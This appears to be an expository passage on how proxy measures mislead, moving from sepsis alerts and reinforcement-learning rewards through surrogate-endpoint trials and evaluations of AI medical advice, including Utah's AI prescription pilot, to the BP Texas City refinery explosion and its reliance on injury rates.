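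Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four health systems. In these systems, its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, and the first version's was 0.65 to 0.84. For each system, they chose the threshold that would identify 60% of sepsis cases. The figures below are per 1,000 visits, except for the AUC and the net benefit. The last three columns are approximate calculations from the published results.

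| Health system | AUC | Sepsis cases | True alarms | False alarms | Net benefit at t = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 41 | 25 | 165 | 0.006 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 64 | 38 | 110 | 0.026 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 35 | 21 | 62 | 0.014 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 18 | 11 | 43 | 0.006 |

MetroHealth had the best AUC but about the same net benefit as Michigan, which had the worst AUC. Sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth, so there were fewer cases to find. A hospital that chose software by its AUC alone could easily overestimate how much the software would help.

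The table counts each visit once, but the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. If every score above the threshold triggers an alert, staff have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis within 12 hours. Software can silence repeated alerts for the same patient, but most of the remaining alerts are false.

The 60% figure also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available. Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded them on Epic's advice because the model is unreliable without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alert would have identified only about 42% of all cases there.

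Sepsis is also hard to define. The study counted a case only if the patient had signs of organ damage and a doctor had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture to look for infection. If nobody recognised a patient's sepsis, it was not counted, and a correct alarm for that patient would have counted as false. Like medical costs, whether a patient met this definition depended on the care they received as well as how ill they were. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* tests the second version against several definitions, partly for this reason.

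By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first. The 2026 study was not designed to test whether the alert saves lives.

### Rewards for treating sepsis

A treatment policy selects what to do, whereas an alert only predicts. The best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from sepsis records is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. Every four hours, it recommends one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. It generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 studies of learned policies in intensive care, 16 of which dealt with drug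 doses.

The AI Clinician's reward was 100 points if a patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. This is close to what most patients want, but it is hard to learn from because it comes only at the end, like a driving reward given only on arrival. The cut-off date also matters. A study of medication choices in the same review rewarded survival until hospital discharge, so it counted a patient who died a week after going home as a success.

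Many researchers therefore add rewards for early signs of recovery. Liventsev, Härmä and Petković (2021), in *Towards Effective Patient Simulators*, describe a sepsis simulator that uses the SOFA score, which adds up the failure of different organs on a scale from 0 to 24. It also uses lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when the body is short of oxygen:

$$r_t=C_0\,I_t+C_1\,\Delta\text{SOFA}_t+C_2\tanh(\Delta\text{lactate}_t)$$

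The Δ terms are changes since the previous step, and I<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the SOFA score is above zero and has not changed, and 0 otherwise. The tanh function levels off, so a huge change in lactate has little more effect than a moderate one. In an earlier study with this formula, Aniruddh Raghu and colleagues (2017) set C<sub>0</sub> to −0.025, C<sub>1</sub> to −0.125 and C<sub>2</sub> to −2. With these values, a fall in lactate from 4 to 3 adds about 1.5 points, as much as a fall of 12 in the SOFA score, which is half its range.

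The SOFA score also depends on treatment. In its standard form, low blood pressure adds one point if the patient gets no vasopressor, while a high vasopressor dose adds four. An agent could therefore improve the score by stopping the drug, even if the patient's blood pressure then fell. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, point out that short-term improvements in such scores are not always associated with survival. They added the two signs that best predicted death in their records, the oxygen level in the blood and the time it takes to clot. But these signs are still surrogate endpoints, and improving them may not prevent death.

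A third option is to estimate the risk of death at each step. Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*, trained a model to estimate p, the probability that a patient would die in hospital, and used its log odds as a cost:

$$\text{cost}_t=\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

This measure combines many signs into one number, but changes in log odds are not proportional to lives saved. Reducing a patient's risk of death from 1% to 0.5% lowers the number by about as much as reducing it from 50% to 33%. Among 200 such patients, the first reduction would save one life and the second would save about 33.

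None of these rewards accounts for what happens to survivors later. Many people have lasting weakness or memory problems after sepsis. Quality-adjusted life years could account for this, but hospital records often stop at discharge. The rewards also leave out the burden of treatment. Parbhoo and colleagues' agent could sedate patients and put them on a ventilator, but its reward had no separate penalty for either. Some patients would refuse a ventilator even if it slightly improved their chance of survival. Liventsev and colleagues note that whether an outcome is good depends partly on the patient's preferences.

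### Estimating the value of an untried policy

Once researchers have learned a policy, they need to know how patients would do under it. Records can't answer this directly because doctors followed a different policy. The usual method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to resemble what the new policy would have chosen:

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}w_kR_k,\qquad w_k=\prod_{t=1}^{T_k}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

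R<sub>k</sub> is the total reward for patient k, and T<sub>k</sub> is the number of decisions about that patient. The weight w<sub>k</sub> compares how likely the new policy and the doctors were to choose the treatment the patient received. If the new policy would never have chosen one of the patient's doses, the weight is zero.

The estimate quickly becomes unreliable as the number of decisions grows. Parbhoo and colleagues' sepsis records covered 18,200 patients, with an average of 13 steps each. If each patient had exactly 13 decisions and doctors chose the new policy's dose half the time, the chance that all 13 doses matched would be 1 in 8,192. Only about two patients would count, each with a weight of 8,192. If the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, one, two or three matching survivors would give an estimated survival rate of 45%, 90% or 135%.

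Weighted importance sampling avoids impossible answers by dividing by the total weight instead of by n. But if only two patients match and both survive, the estimate is 100%. The *doubly robust* estimate combines the weights with a model that predicts the outcome. It works well if either the weights or the model is accurate, but when few patients match, it relies mainly on the model. All these methods work better when the new policy resembles the doctors' policy. If doctors had chosen the new policy's dose 80% of the time, about 1,000 of the 18,200 patients would match at all 13 steps.

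A doubly robust estimate can still be implausible. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise*, used one to estimate that 97.8% of patients would survive under their learned sepsis policy, compared with 83.3% under the doctors' policy. It is very hard to believe that changing only the doses of fluids and vasopressors would cut deaths from 16.7% to 2.2%, especially since, as Liu, See and colleagues note, most randomised trials in intensive care have found no benefit.

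The estimates also changed a lot with the setup. When Wu and colleagues reduced the number of features from 45 to 37, one algorithm's estimated survival rate rose from 89.4% to 96.5%. Removing redundant features can improve a policy, but a seven-point gain in survival more likely reflects a weakness in the estimate. Good results across several such studies are weaker evidence than they seem, because many of the studies use MIMIC, a database from a single hospital in Boston.

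### Rare treatments with lucky outcomes

Another problem with training a policy on records is that an agent searching for the best treatment tends to choose one whose recorded results were good by chance. In the sepsis simulator that Liventsev and colleagues describe, some treatments had occurred only a few times in the records and every patient who received them had survived, so the simulator modelled them as certain cures. Liventsev and colleagues call these treatments "silver bullets" and warn that they could be very harmful in real life.

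Suppose the usual treatment has a survival rate of 80%, and there are 100 unusual combinations of doses with a true survival rate of 60%. If doctors have tried each combination on three patients, the chance that all three survived is 0.6³, or about 22%. About 22 of the combinations will therefore show a survival rate of 100%, and an agent that estimates survival from these records alone will rate each of them above the usual treatment.

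Designers can exclude rare treatments or keep the agent close to what doctors do. Wu and colleagues used doctors' choices to guide the agent when a patient's SOFA score was below 5, and the resulting policy gave lower doses of vasopressors than one trained without this guidance. Such limits reduce the role of luck but can also rule out a better policy, as in the Covid-19 simulations.

### Hidden differences between patients

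A comparison of treatments can fail even with plenty of records for each one, because doctors know things that aren't in the records. Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the records, but doctors can see that 500 of them are sicker. Whichever dose they get, 40% of the sicker patients and 10% of the others will die. Doctors tend to give the sicker patients the high dose.

| | Low dose | High dose |
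|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 100, of whom 40 die | 400, of whom 160 die |
| Other patients | 400, of whom 40 die | 100, of whom 10 die |
| Overall death rate | 16% | 34% |

The dose has no effect on any patient, but the low dose appears to cut the death rate by more than half. Collecting a million records would make this estimate more precise but no less wrong. Importance sampling does not correct the error either, because it assumes that the recorded state includes everything that affects both the doctors' choice and the outcome. Parbhoo and colleagues acknowledge that all the estimates they use depend on an assumption of this kind.

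Obermeyer and colleagues asked whether patients with the same score were equally ill. The records contained both the scores and the illnesses, so their main finding does not depend on knowing what would have happened under a different treatment. Similarly, researchers testing Epic's alert can count false alarms without knowing whether an alarm changed anyone's care.

The AI Clinician's results are harder to interpret. Komorowski and colleagues found that death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to its recommendations. This would happen if its doses were better, but also if doctors gave different doses mainly when they saw that a patient was doing badly.

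In 2025 Alexandre Kalimouttou and colleagues used patient records to learn when to start vasopressin, a drug that doctors may add when the usual vasopressor, noradrenaline, is not enough. Their policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%, and it generally recommended starting vasopressin when the noradrenaline dose was lower. Patients whose doctors had acted as the policy recommended had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for recorded differences. If 30% of patients would otherwise die, this reduction would lower the figure to about 26%.

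The study was careful and used data from many hospitals, but an unrecorded difference between patients could still account for a gap of this size. In the example above, if doctors instead give the high dose to 300 of the sicker patients and 200 of the others, a much weaker preference, the death rates are 22% for the low dose and 28% for the high one, even though the dose still has no effect. For this to explain the vasopressin result, something missing from the records would have to strongly affect survival and also have influenced when doctors started the drug.

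Researchers can calculate how strong such a difference would need to be to change the result. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, recommend repeating an analysis with different assumed levels of an unobserved factor to see how much the conclusion changes. This can show that a result is fragile, but not whether the factor exists. A randomized trial avoids the problem because doctors' impressions of their patients don't influence who gets which treatment.

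## Clinical trials of measures and treatments

A randomised trial can test a performance measure as well as a treatment. Doctors often judge a treatment by a *surrogate endpoint*, a laboratory value or sign that stands in for an outcome that matters to the patient, such as symptoms or survival. For example, people with high blood sugar die earlier on average, but lowering it might not help if illness is what raised it. To find out, researchers randomly assign patients to a treatment that lowers blood sugar or to ordinary care, and compare the number of deaths in the two groups.

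The effect on deaths has two parts:

$$\Delta Y=b\,\Delta S+u$$

ΔS is the change the treatment causes in the surrogate, b is the effect of each unit of that change on the outcome Y, and u is everything else the treatment does to Y. A study that records only the surrogate measures ΔS, while a trial that counts deaths measures ΔY, the total change in Y, which includes harms nobody thought to measure. The trial cannot separate b from u, so a bad result may mean that the surrogate does not affect survival or that the treatment causes other harm.

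In each of the three trials below, the treatment improved the surrogate and more patients died.

| Trial | Surrogate | Follow-up | Deaths with treatment to improve it | Deaths in comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | Extra heartbeats | 10 months on average | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |
| ACCORD | Long-term blood sugar | 3.5 years on average | 257 (about 5.0%) | 203 (about 4.0%) |
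| NICE-SUGAR | Blood sugar in intensive care | 90 days | 829 of 3,010 (27.5%) | 751 of 3,012 (24.9%) |

### Extra heartbeats

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress these beats. A pilot study compared four of these drugs with a placebo in 500 patients, too few to show an effect on deaths, according to the trial record on Veeva.

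The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was large enough to measure the drugs' effect on deaths. Its researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and randomised only those whose extra heartbeats the drugs suppressed. Everyone who went on to take a drug had therefore already improved on the surrogate measure, which made CAST an unusually direct test of whether that improvement prevented deaths. NEJM Journal Watch reported that patients taking encainide or flecainide died at more than twice the rate of those taking a placebo. This was about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

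The count of extra beats did not measure the heart's ability to survive a crisis. Non-fatal heart attacks and rhythm problems were about equally common in both groups. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a case report and literature review, notes that such events were more likely to kill patients who were taking the drugs. The researchers could not explain why. They then tested a third drug, moricizine, and stopped that trial early too because of higher mortality.

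### Long-term blood sugar

*HbA1c* is the percentage of haemoglobin, a protein in the blood, that has glucose attached to it. It reflects a person's average blood sugar over the past two or three months. *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) describes the ACCORD trial, which studied 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. The intensive treatment group aimed for an HbA1c below 6% and reached 6.4%. The other group aimed for 7.0 to 7.9% and reached 7.5%. The researchers stopped the intensive treatment early because more people in that group had died.

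HbA1c reflects average blood sugar, so it does not show dangerous lows, and a low even improves the result. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* reports that severe low blood sugar affected 16.2% of the intensive group and 5.1% of the other group. HbA1c also does not measure weight gain or the side effects of taking several drugs at once.

It is unclear which of these omissions mattered most. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk*, a 2026 review, reports the view that low blood sugar was responsible. But NEJM Journal Watch noted that few of the deaths were attributable to it. A later analysis found the extra risk only among intensively treated patients whose average HbA1c stayed above 7%. The harm may therefore have come from intensifying treatment when patients' blood sugar did not fall, although those patients may also have differed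 from the rest in other ways.

In another large trial, ADVANCE, the intensive group also reached an HbA1c of about 6.4%. In that group, 7% fewer patients died than in the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. The same HbA1c can evidently come with different outcomes, depending on the patients and on how doctors reach it. HbA1c still has some value as a measure. In ACCORD, eye disease got worse over four years in 7.3% of the intensive group, compared with 10.4% of the other group. A patient might value that benefit, but probably wouldn't accept a higher risk of death to get it.

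### Blood sugar in intensive care

Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar even if they do not have diabetes. In 2001, a trial of 1,548 surgical patients at one hospital found that keeping blood sugar close to normal reduced deaths. A second trial at the same hospital, with 1,200 medical patients, found no such reduction, as *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults* recounts. Professional organisations still recommended tight control, and an American surgical programme adopted it as a measure of hospital quality, as *Quantity Over Quality* describes.

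*Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) then reported the NICE-SUGAR trial, which compared a blood glucose target of 81 to 108 milligrams per decilitre with a target of 180 or less in 42 hospitals. Tight control lowered average glucose, the surrogate measure, from 144 to 115, but led to about one extra death for every 38 patients. A hospital that scored well on the quality measure could therefore have been harming patients.

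Average blood sugar again did not show episodes of low blood sugar. Severe episodes, with readings of 40 or less, occurred in 6.8% of patients under tight control and 0.5% of the others. The American College of Cardiology's *Normoglycemia in Intensive Care Evaluation–Survival Using Glucose Algorithm Regulation* (2013) cautions that the harm could have come from these severe episodes, from low blood sugar in general or from insulin itself. The trial's researchers later found that patients who had severe episodes were more likely to die even if they had received no insulin, so low blood sugar may partly be a sign of how ill a patient is.

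In 2023 Jan Gunst and colleagues reported a trial of 9,230 intensive-care patients in which software guided the insulin doses for tight blood-sugar control. Only about 1% of the tightly controlled patients had severely low blood sugar, and their death rate was about the same as the other group's. Tight control seems to do little harm or good when it avoids such lows. However, the patients did not receive early intravenous feeding, which may also have affected the result.

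### Time in range

Automated insulin delivery systems do for people with type 1 diabetes what the simulated insulin agent did for its virtual patient. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and software adjusts the dose from an insulin pump. Doctors judge the result with two main measures:

$$\text{time in range}=\frac{\text{readings from 70 to 180}}{\text{all readings}},\qquad \text{time low}=\frac{\text{readings below 70}}{\text{all readings}}$$

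An international panel recommended in 2019 that most adults with diabetes spend more than 70% of the time with their glucose in the target range and less than 4% of it below 70 mg/dL, including less than 1% below 54 mg/dL. The 70% figure is a goal, and the other two are like the limits in a constrained decision process.

Two people can have the same average glucose but spend different amounts of time in range. Suppose one person's glucose stays at 150 all day, while another's is 50 for two hours, 130 for 14 hours and 210 for eight hours. Both average 150, but the first person is in range 100% of the time, and the second is in range 58% of the time and low for 8% of it.

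Time in range needs a separate limit on low readings, because it counts a reading of 190 and a reading of 45 the same way, as out of range. If one software setting gives 70% in range and 2% low, and another gives 74% in range and 8% low, the second has the better time in range but exceeds the limit on lows.

In the six-month pivotal trial of one system, Control-IQ, Sue Brown and colleagues (2019) randomised 168 people aged 14 to 71 to the automated system or to a sensor and a pump without full automation. The automated system increased time in range by 11 percentage points, or about 2 hours 40 minutes a day, and reduced time with low blood glucose by about 13 minutes a day. Nobody in either group had a severe low. One person using the automated system had *ketoacidosis*, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood caused by too little insulin.

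Time in range is still a surrogate, but evidence connects it to outcomes. A trial of 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes, published in 1993, showed that intensive insulin treatment slowed damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves but tripled the rate of severe low blood sugar. Roy Beck and colleagues (2019) reanalyzed that trial's blood tests and found that each 10-percentage-point drop in time in range was associated with a 64% higher rate of worsening eye disease. This is an association within the trial, so it does not prove that every method of raising time in range will protect the eyes.

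Evidence from ordinary use is more mixed. In 2025 Beate Karges and colleagues compared almost 14,000 young people with type 1 diabetes, about half of whom used automated systems. Users had fewer comas from low blood sugar (about 0.6 per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.9) but more ketoacidosis (about 1.7, compared with 1.0). Ketoacidosis can develop within hours if a pump's tube comes loose, and a few hours of high blood sugar barely change a month's time in range. The study was not randomised, so families who chose automation may have differed from the others. Even so, ketoacidosis seems to be an omitted attribute that needs its own measure.

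Time in range and time low have together held up better than a single average because time low records the harm that pursuing time in range is most likely to cause. Someone who raises time in range by giving too much insulin will also raise time low. The same sensor measures both every day, so this harm can be detected before it leads to a coma. However, no trial of these systems has been large and long enough to compare deaths, the outcome on which the averages failed.

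### Marking AI advice with doctors' rubrics

AI systems that give medical advice also need a measure. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, contains 5,000 conversations with questions from patients or clinicians. With the help of 262 doctors, its designers wrote a rubric for each one, a list of things a good or bad reply might include. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model marks the reply, and its score is

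$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{points for all criteria met}}{\text{total of the positive points available}}$$

At the release, OpenAI's o3 model scored 60% and its older GPT-4o scored 32%.

This score is a weighted sum, so good features can compensate for dangerous ones. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for sending the patient to hospital, 5 for explaining why and 5 for asking about other medicines, and subtracts 8 for suggesting a harmful dose. A reply that does all four scores 12 out of 20, or 60%. A reply that only sends the patient to hospital scores 50%, although most doctors would prefer it. Longer replies also have more chances to earn points, even though a frightened patient may not read them in full.

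Later tests have put more emphasis on harm. *First, Do NOHARM* (Wu et al., 2025) tested 31 models on 100 real cases that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists. Experts rated how harmful or helpful each possible action would be. The worst models made severely harmful recommendations in about 22% of cases, while the best were safer than the generalist doctors who took the same test. About three quarters of the errors were omissions, such as failing to order a necessary test. Scores on existing benchmarks were only moderately correlated with safety.

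All of these tests mark what a model writes. They do not show what a person does after reading it.

### Trials of AI advice

A 2026 trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues shows how much worse chatbots can perform when people use them than when they are tested alone. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what condition the person described might have and what to do next. Some participants could use one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever sources they liked. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots, they identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, which was no better than the control group. Chatbot users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several.

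The chatbots dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also imagining their symptoms. Still, a rubric that scores answers to complete questions would have missed the problem, whichever model was tested.

Results with clinicians have been more favourable. Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool that checks clinicians' decisions during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. In a 2025 study of 39,849 visits, clinicians randomly given access to the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, as judged by independent doctors. When asked later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group.

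That last difference could easily be due to chance. A trial would need about 24,000 patients in each group to reliably detect a difference of that size, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The study provides good evidence that the tool reduces errors but only weak evidence about whether it affects health. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so fewer errors may produce only a small improvement in how they feel.

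Advice from AI can also make doctors' diagnoses less accurate. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnostic cases with advice from a language model. The researchers put errors into some of the advice given to half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who received sound advice, even though all of them had been trained to use AI. Because the errors were deliberate, the trial shows how much wrong advice lowers doctors' scores, but not how often models give it.

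In cancer screening, researchers have come closer to measuring patient outcomes. The Swedish MASAI trial randomised 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening by two radiologists or to screening in which AI decided how many radiologists should read each scan. AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers, but detection is a surrogate outcome because some of those cancers might never have caused harm. The trial therefore counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often the ones screening has missed. The final results, published in 2026, showed 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference may be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that AI support was substantially worse. It will take longer to establish whether AI support saves lives.

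### What Utah's prescription pilot counts as success

Since January 2026, Utah has allowed an AI system from Doctronic to renew prescriptions for long-term conditions. The state waived its own rules to permit this, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The system verifies the patient's identity, checks a national record of dispensed medicines and asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses. It then approves the renewal or refers the patient to a doctor.

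The measures of success are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. Each phase adds measures to those of the previous phase.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review | Measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests approved, agreement with doctors, successful transmission |
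| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | How often patients or pharmacists ask for a doctor |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction, time to renewal |

None of these is a health outcome, and the list does not give target values. The agreement also provides for a yearly review of clinical outcomes. Doctronic must report any harm it learns of from a renewal, but it might never learn about a patient who becomes ill and goes to a different doctor.

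The share of requests approved is an odd measure of success, because a system can raise it by approving requests it should refuse. Measuring how often doctors agree with the system helps detect this. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the state's figures for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9% of recommendations, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious.

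In 1,000 requests, that would mean about 65 renewals the doctor was not ready to approve and 87 unnecessary referrals. A single agreement rate, here about 85%, counts both kinds of disagreement equally, although an unnecessary referral only delays a prescription and a bad renewal can injure someone. The doctors also based their judgement on information the AI had gathered, so if that information left out a recent heart attack, a doctor could agree with a dangerous renewal.

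The list of medicines the system could renew included flecainide, one of the two drugs that increased deaths in CAST. Flecainide can suit people with certain rhythm disorders and otherwise healthy hearts, but a record of dispensed medicines does not show whether a patient has had a heart attack since the last prescription. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide and similar drugs from the list, and adding blood tests and doctors' visits for several others.

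In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) rejected the request because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That defence is fair for the first phase but does not apply to the third.

The state justifies the pilot by arguing that many people stop taking medicines they need. The memorandum cites an estimate that links this to about 125,000 American deaths a year. According to the memorandum, officials are tracking adherence, safety and cost. Adherence is another proxy, because taking a drug reliably helps only if the drug is still right for the patient, and better adherence in CAST would probably have led to more deaths.

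About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Most outcome measures were due in later phases. Meanwhile, the state has approved more pilots, and by October 2026 the companies involved also included Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Without a comparison group, it will be hard to tell whether patients who use such a service do better because of it. The state could find out by offering the service to a random half of applicants first and comparing their health with that of the others.

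### Limits of trials

Randomisation makes the two groups in a trial comparable with each other, but not necessarily typical of other patients. Finfer and colleagues assessed 40,171 patients for NICE-SUGAR and randomised 6,104, or 15%. They excluded 12,733 because they would probably be eating the next day, so the result applies to people who are seriously ill for several days. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors have applied CAST's findings too widely, extending them to people with many other heart conditions although the trial included only patients who had had a heart attack.

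Follow-up is often too short to show the whole effect. In the 1993 trial of intensive insulin treatment, the benefit to the eyes was clear after six and a half years, but a clear reduction in heart disease took about 17 years to appear. A six-month trial such as Control-IQ could not have detected either.

Small studies also miss rare harms. If none of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases of Utah's pilot were seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 400, or 2,500 people if the system served a million.

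A trial can only compare the outcomes its researchers record. NICE-SUGAR's planned outcomes included deaths, organ failure, infections, transfusions and days of treatment. They did not include survivors' memory, strength or ability to return to work, so the trial could not have shown a difference between the groups in any of these.

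## Accident investigations

Accident investigators start with a harm and work backwards through equipment, software, instructions and budgets to the decisions that allowed it. Because they don't choose outcomes in advance, as researchers in a clinical trial do, they can uncover an attribute that nobody had thought to measure. They can also show what people gained by neglecting it.

However, an investigation can't show how often such decisions lead to harm, because investigators rarely visit places where nothing went wrong. Suppose 90 out of 100 refineries judge their safety by injury rates and the other ten do not. Even if this had no effect on the risk, about nine out of ten explosions would happen at refineries that relied on injury rates, and investigators might blame the practice. Someone would have to compare the explosion rates of the two groups to find out whether it matters.

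### The overfilled tower at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, near Houston, killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), an independent federal agency, conducted 370 interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents for its report on the accident, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

Workers were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after a month of maintenance. The startup procedure required them to send liquid from the tower to storage while they pumped more in. But an operator had closed the outlet valve, and the crew pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours without removing any.

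The instruments did not show the operators that they were overfilling the tower. The level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom, and it showed the level falling even as the tower overfilled. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The control screen did not clearly show that far more liquid was going in than coming out. The tower also had no independent automatic shutdown to stop the flow, which could have corrected the operators' error.

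Liquid eventually spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower and ran down to the relief valves, 148 feet below. Its weight raised the pressure there from about 21 to 64 pounds per square inch. The valves opened for six minutes and discharged the liquid into a drum with a stack open to the air. The drum overflowed, and liquid shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of flammable vapour. A diesel truck idling about 25 feet from the drum probably ignited it. The people killed were contractors working in or around temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

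The relief valves kept the tower from bursting, as designed, but they moved the danger to the drum and the people near it.

### Injury rates and process safety

Before the explosion, BP took Texas City's very low injury rate as a sign that the refinery was safe. American workplaces calculate this rate as

$$\text{injury rate}=\frac{\text{recordable injuries and illnesses}\times 200{,}000}{\text{hours worked}}$$

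The 200,000 hours are what 100 full-time employees work in a year. The official rate leaves out deaths. BP included them, but counted each death the same as any other recordable injury, such as a cut that needed stitches. At a site with 2,600 full-time workers, one death would raise BP's rate by only about 0.04. Texas City had 23 deaths in the 30 years before the explosion, or about one every 16 months, and a manager watching only the injury rate would hardly have noticed them.

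Counting deaths separately would have helped, but a more basic flaw was that the rate mostly reflected accidents such as falls and strains, which cause most workplace injuries. Handrails and protective clothing can reduce these injuries, but they don't prevent accidents caused by a broken level alarm. Engineers call the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases *process safety*. It depends on things like instruments, pressure limits and the condition of pipes. A plant can improve its personal safety for years while its process safety gets worse.

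The CSB found that campaigns, goals and rewards at Texas City focused on personal safety. The federal workplace regulator also concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, and so paid less attention to rare disasters. The company and its regulator both relied on injuries as a proxy for safety, so each was less likely to notice the other's mistake.

Better evidence was available. The same stack had already released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most earlier startups. Neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, investigated these events. In 2002, BP engineers proposed connecting the system to a flare, which would have burned the vapour safely, but the company chose a cheaper option. BP also set targets to cut budgets by 25% in 1999 and another 25% in 2005, and the central training staff fell from 28 to eight.

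The financial losses alone exceeded $1.5 billion, so even a company that cared only about money should have taken the risk seriously. Suppose a flare would have cost $15 million more than the cheaper option. Buying it would have made financial sense if it reduced the chance of such an accident by just one percentage point over its lifetime. BP's failure to estimate the risk properly may therefore have mattered as much as the value it placed on its workers' lives.

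BP's own account put more emphasis on its staff. EHS Today's *BP* (2005) reports that the company found employees' failure to follow procedures was a critical factor and made the consequences much worse. But Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006) shows that the company also blamed the location of the trailers and the design of the stack.

The CSB agreed that operators had departed from the procedure and examined why. They were probably exhausted after working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, their instructions were out of date, and they had no simulator to practise startups on. The CSB's explanation is more useful for preventing another accident, because new operators would have faced the same conditions.

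### The Baker panel

BP commissioned an outside review of all five of its US refineries at the CSB's urging. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker, studied the company's safety culture and management and did not try to determine what had caused the explosion.

The panel reached the same conclusion as the CSB about injury rates. According to Izundu, it found that BP had greatly improved personal safety and mistaken this for evidence of acceptable process safety. It also found serious process-safety problems at all five refineries. These findings are stronger evidence than a single accident that the problem was widespread at BP, but they don't show how common it was at other companies.

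The panel concluded that BP had not effectively held its managers accountable for process safety, and recommended tying a significant share of refinery managers' pay to it. The panel was more cautious about blaming cost-cutting than the CSB, which said that it had impaired safety. The panel found that BP had not always provided the resources that process safety needed, but it did not have enough evidence to conclude that the company had deliberately withheld money to cut costs.

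The panel also found a lack of trust and open communication between managers and workers at three refineries, including Texas City. The CSB reported that some Texas City workers feared retaliation if they raised safety problems. Such fear makes any measure based on reports unreliable, because the number of recorded problems can fall when people stop reporting them.

### API Recommended Practice 754

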